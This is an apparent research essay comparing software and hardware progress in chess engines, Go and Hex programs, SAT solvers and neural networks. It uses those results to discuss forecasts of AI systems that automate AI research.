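Here a is the number of pairs the new engine won by 2 to 0, b is the number it won by 1½ to ½, and c and d are the numbers it lost by the same scores. Version 17 led by 205 points on this scale with balanced openings and by 221 with the others. When version 14 had eight times as much time, the leads were 48 and 50, compared with 7 and 46 in ordinary Elo. So a good part of the apparent ceiling comes from the choice of openings and the use of Elo.

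Efficiency could keep improving even if ratings had reached a true ceiling. If several engines played perfectly, programmers could still reduce the compute needed for perfect play, as well as the compute needed to reach 2,850 points.

At the other end of the curve, on very slow computers, there may be little computation left to save, because an engine needs some minimum amount to find a good move. Nobody knows what this minimum is. Meloni found that Leela Chess Zero plays above 2,200 when it looks at only one node per move, and at around 3,000 with 100 nodes. However, its search is about a thousand times slower than Stockfish's even with a good graphics card, so it can still use a lot of compute when it searches few nodes.

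The available data for slow machines suggest diminishing returns. NNUE brought no improvement in the smallest searches, and the estimated doubling time at Kasparov's level lengthened after 2016. A better evaluation provides limited help to an engine that overlooks tactics a few moves deep, as Stockfish 17.1 often did at the equivalent of 50 nodes per second.

### What became of the 2020 forecast

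In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), hippke made two predictions that later results can test. One, given without a date, was that future algorithms would probably make 100 to 1,000 times better use of the hardware of the day.

The best test so far is Stockfish 18's win against Houdini 6 at 100 to 1, which Kovaci ran in April 2026. It implies an overhang factor of 240 to 900. Some of that progress came before 2020: Stockfish's efficiency in the developers' fast games rose by a factor of about 1.9 between versions 8 and 11, so it seems reasonable to divide by two. That leaves a factor of 120 to 450 for the six years between the releases of versions 11 and 18. Progress at this level of play has therefore probably already reached the lower end of hippke's range.

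hippke also predicted that returns would diminish on a 486, and guessed that the total overhang there would stay below a factor of 1,000. Multiplying Stockfish 8's advantage over Shredder 9 by Stockfish 17.1's advantage over Stockfish 8 gives a total between 380 and 6,800, which casts doubt on that guess.

That result assumes a modern processor, though. Without vector instructions, NNUE would run slowly on an old one and probably make the engine weaker than Stockfish 8, so the guess still looks sound for a real 486. Someone could overturn it by writing an engine for such a machine with a much smaller network or a better classical evaluation.

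hippke's two predictions are compatible because they apply to different strengths. Software has gone on making much better use of fast computers, while the extra gain for a 1994 desktop has been small or nil.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have measured how much compute every major release needs to reach the same few playing strengths. Kominek's curves for five Stockfish versions come closest. Their steepest gains per doubling of nodes were 100 points for version 1.31, 119 for 2.11, 150 for 5, 229 for 11 and 319 for 16. These versions were released between 2009 and 2023, and the steepest gain grew by 8 to 10% per year in each interval between them, including the one in which NNUE was introduced. This favours a trend over a single jump, though a sample of five versions could easily miss a short jump. Kominek also limited nodes instead of time, and he notes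 that the work per node changed by a factor of around two over the series.

A full experiment could take about fifteen engines, from Rebel 6 and Fruit through Rybka to Stockfish 19, and four target strengths, such as 2,400, 2,850, 3,200 and 3,500. For each target, the experimenter would choose a few reference engines at fixed speeds, so that no result depended on an engine playing its own relatives. The experimenter would then adjust each tested engine's thinking time until it scored 50% against them. All games should run on one core of the same computer and start from openings that keep draws rare. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* recommends matching the old machine's memory as well. A second run without vector instructions would show which gains an old processor could have used.

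Plotting the logarithm of the required time against release date would give four lines, one for each strength. A one-off jump would appear as a single step between level stretches, a steady trend as a straight slope, and an approaching limit as a slope that flattens. If the lines for higher strengths fell faster than those for lower ones, the difference would measure adaptation to hardware.

With 2,000 games for each of the 60 combinations, the experiment would need 120,000 games. If the games averaged two minutes, a 16-core computer could finish them in about ten days. The main difficulty is testing the old engines at the higher strengths, because they would need far longer games and might never reach the target. In those cases, the experimenter could report only a minimum for the compute required.

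## What carries over to other games and to AI forecasting

Go programs stayed weak long after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, and then improved very suddenly. In 1997, as Thompson and colleagues recount, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

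| Program | Chips used while playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 rating points stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and it used a twelfth as many TPUs, the chips Google designed for neural networks. Thompson and colleagues estimate that Go programs gained an average of 84 points per year, so this was about 17 years of normal progress in a year and a half, although the two rating scales differ.

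DeepMind had moved much of the computation from playing to training. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To train the network, DeepMind had the program play against itself, searching 1,600 positions before each move. DeepMind then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search ranked highest and the winner of the game. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated for 40 days and 29 million games. If games averaged 200 moves, this took about 9 trillion network evaluations. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the training compute of leading AI systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero.

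Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go, almost the same as the 242 in chess. But compute accounted for only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess. They measured compute in operations per second, which leaves out how long a program trained. Their trend line therefore cannot explain improvements like AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee, and the similar slopes for Go and chess may well be a coincidence.

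### Go with one playout per move

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* claimed that KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in a similar way, ranks 5 dan on the Online Go Server with one processor core and one playout per move. That is the level of a strong amateur. With one playout, the network evaluates only the current position, and the program plays the move the network rates highest, without looking ahead.

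The claim holds up, and it probably understates the strength of later networks. In the forum thread *What is the strength of KataGo?*, a contributor reports that KataGo held 8 dan on another server, KGS, under the same restriction. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) compared KataGo without search to human players on KGS and placed it roughly among the top 100 in Europe. The paper also used a chain of matches between programs to estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. This second estimate depends on a guess about how far one program surpasses the best humans, so it could easily be wrong by a few hundred rating points. KataGo also has weaknesses that a specially trained opponent can exploit.

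The commenter added that older engines could not reach this rank even on large computing clusters, but gave no test results for them.

These results suggest that Go once had a very large overhang in playing compute. KataGo's 40-block network needs 33 billion operations to evaluate a position. A 200 MHz Pentium can do at most about 200 million floating-point operations per second, so with one evaluation per move it would take nearly three minutes to play each move, about the pace of tournament chess. The network has around 46 million weights, which take up 92 MB at two bytes each. That was more memory than a typical home computer had in 1997, but an expensive one could have held it.

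Nobody could have trained it, however, because AlphaGo Zero's 9 trillion evaluations, at three minutes each, would have taken the same Pentium about 50 million years. That is 500 times the rough estimate for the testing behind Stockfish 8. People in the 1990s could have found some of the missing chess improvements with their own computers, but the main improvement in Go was almost entirely out of their reach.

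Better software later let programs train with much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, after 1.4 GPU-years of training instead of 74, a reduction of about 50-fold. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, put the reduction at 40-fold on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Among other changes, Wu had the program search thoroughly on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, so that it finished more games and the network had more results to learn from. He also trained the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end, so that it could learn from a loss which area it had misjudged.

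Even with a 50-fold saving, the Pentium would still need a million years to do the work. KataGo's developers and volunteers also kept adding compute to make the program stronger, and by 2022 its latest network had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, about 31 times as much as Wu's original run.

DeepMind may not have made the best use of its training compute either. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs for Connect Four and Pentago and worked out the best network size for each training budget. If the same rule holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. They caution that Go is a much bigger game and that a larger network would have been slower to run in timed games.

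### Trading training for thinking time in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace computation during play. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, and had the snapshots play each other. Jones used an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards to set the top of the rating scale.

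Between random play and nearly perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size, or about 150 points per doubling. The gains stopped near perfect play because there was almost no room left to improve.

Jones then changed the amount of search during play, from one node per move to 512. Ten times as much training compensated for about fifteen times less playing compute. To play equally well on a computer 100 times slower, a program would therefore need

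10^(log 100 / log 15) ≈ 50 times as much training

More training can replace search only until the program is down to one node per move, because then there is no search left to remove. Within that limit, this substitution explains how a slow computer can play so well with a network that someone else has trained. The training happens once, and every machine that runs the network saves computation on every move.

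Jones warns that such regular results could be specific to Hex, whose rules are very simple. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between compute and strength in their two games. Nobody seems to have measured the same exchange rate for chess or Go at full size.

### The SAT time leap

The closest parallel outside games comes from SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Engineers use them to check circuit designs, among other things. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem and 512 MB of memory on both machines. The table shows how many of 200 problems each solver solved.

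| Solver | Computer of 1999 | Computer of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved slightly more problems on average than old solvers on the new one, 94 compared with 80. Both groups solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

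The old solvers on the old computer solve an average of 53 of the 200 problems. The new computer alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138, which is 70 more than the sum of the separate gains. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when the new solvers run on the new computer. Part of this effect could come from the choice of problems, since it depends on how many are slightly too hard for each combination of solvers and computer.

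Results for individual solvers also suggest that programs are adapted to the hardware of their time. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition and came first on the modern computer, but it was the worst of the three new solvers on the Pentium. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines. Grasp solved only three more problems on a computer 20 years newer, similar to how the strength curve of the 1995 champion chess program flattens out.

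Christiano wanted the best modern engine for a slow machine. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open contest on old hardware because developers would have rewritten their solvers for it, which the team thought would be unfair to the old solvers. Their results therefore show how new solvers perform on an old computer without being rewritten for it, and the best possible solver for that computer would presumably do better.

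### From chess to AI research

When AI systems do AI research, research effort could grow enormously. Christiano wanted the chess data to forecast how much this growth would improve the software.

He concluded from the comparison with Fritz that a chess project with 20 years of extra software progress would have needed about one-fiftieth of the compute of the 1995 leader. He regards this as evidence about how quickly AI could advance if research sped up. The advantage is large, but a rich competitor could have overcome it by buying more computers. He added that the factor would be much greater with Deep Blue as the starting point.

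The factor of 50 applies to a project that only aims to match the leader's play. A project that used all of its hardware would have gained far more. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, with three minutes per move, Stockfish 8 would search about 1.1 million nodes per move, which gives it an estimated rating between 3,000 and 3,200, well above Kasparov's. Forecasters who want to predict what AI can do, rather than how much hardware it needs, would therefore underestimate the effect of a sudden improvement in software if they relied on the factor of 50.

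Another limitation is that the chess record gives the improvement per year, but not the improvement from doubling the research. Working that out would require an estimate of the total investment in chess engines over time, which Christiano offered a prize for. Much of the recent work on Stockfish was testing, so faster researchers would soon have had to wait for computers to play the games.

### The objections to using chess

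One commenter argued that chess was a biased choice, because a problem has a long record of steady progress only if nobody solved it quickly. Chess programs improved through many small, specialized tricks. For some other problems, a single paper has reduced the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while for some very old ones nearly all the improvement has come from hardware. The commenter said we can learn about advanced AI from chess only if we have a reason to think that progress in both falls at the same place in this range.

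Christiano accepted that people choose board games partly because there is an obvious way to start, so progress begins early. But he knew of very few enormous leaps on problems people already cared about, and he asked for examples. He thought machine learning also progressed by slowly accumulating little tricks. He expected progress on AI that helps with research to look more like progress on chess, SAT solving, image recognition and factoring than progress on a problem like multiplication, and he wanted data from many such fields.

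Grace's survey of several fields suggests a bias in the opposite direction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that she found software gains in these fields to be 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, but advised treating this as optimistic. Problems attract attention when they improve quickly, and those with good measures of success probably improve faster than others. So it is unclear whether chess makes software progress look too slow or too fast. Go partly supports the commenter, since it was a famous problem and AlphaGo Zero was a real leap, though it depended on a great deal of training compute.

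The commenter who brought up KataGo objected that neural networks had changed the field. The strongest programs now learn from self-play, which was impossible on computers 20 years earlier. In this view, the improvement came from hardware that made old neural network algorithms practical. Christiano answered that this would matter if neural network research followed different rules from other software research, but he had seen no evidence that it did. If doubling the research doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks.

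The commenter was right about the training but went too far in calling the algorithms old. Silver and colleagues trained four types of network on the same set of games. A residual network, a newer design, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the prediction of moves and winners in one network added about 600 more. Wu's 50-fold saving also came from better methods.

hippke replied with data from Leela Chess Zero. Its rating rises with the logarithm of compute, as it does for ordinary engines, but it gains slightly more at the fast end and does worse at the slow end. If other networks behave like this, they will leave less of an overhang on old machines than classical programs do.

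### Efficiency gains in neural networks

Since that discussion, researchers have measured progress in neural networks directly. Their estimates are for the compute used in training, whereas the overhang factors in chess are for the compute used in play. An early paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued a year later that this could be about ten times too high, because better methods and larger training runs tend to arrive together.

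Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of these gains. They removed later improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more training it then needed. Most improvements cut the training needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

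They then trained both types at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. At 10^16 operations, a very small training run, total progress since 2012 may be only about 20-fold, less than they expect from ten years of Moore's law. At the scale of 2023 training runs, about a million times larger, they estimate 3,360-fold progress. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and training data contributes 3.7.

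The arithmetic resembles that of the chess curves. Suppose that the avoidable error falls as C^(−α) for the old network and as C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. For equal error, the old network needs more compute by a factor proportional to

C^(β/α − 1)

The overhang factor grows with compute (C) even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues find that modern transformers gain 63% per year on LSTMs when training compute grows 4.1-fold per year, so the advantage grows as roughly C^0.35. For Stockfish 14 and 17, the overhang factor rose from about 6 to about 16 when the games became six times as long, which corresponds to C^0.55. The Stockfish result comes from a single pair of engines over a narrow range, so only the general pattern is comparable.

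By Christiano's formula, adaptation in language models would be 3,360 / 20, or about 170. This matches adaptation to hardware in chess, though the transformer's inventors did not necessarily have the computers of 2023 in mind.

The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does in chess. The modern transformers in this example improve by 63% per year when measured against LSTMs, but show no improvement when measured against a plain transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

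In one respect, these results count against Christiano's reply. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale, more than all the small improvements combined. NNUE never accounted for such a large share of the gain in chess. But the total is extrapolated from experiments on networks with at most 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change it considerably. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain. Their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

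*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what this implies for AI that automates AI research. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Doubling A then always doubles capability. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while T is greater than A. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have a limited effect until people had built enough computers to use it.

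Chess fits neither model. Stockfish 8's advantage over Fritz varies with playing strength, whereas under the first model it would be constant. Under the extreme alternative, Stockfish 8 would have had almost no advantage on 1995 hardware, but it needed only a fiftieth of the compute that Fritz did. The small-scale gains in language models, between 8-fold and 20-fold, are also too large for the extreme alternative. A burst of automated research would probably bring a substantial improvement on existing computers and a larger one as more computers became available.

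It might also miss some of the best ideas at first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test and still be valuable at large scale. The Stockfish change of May 2026 that helped only in very long games may be an example.
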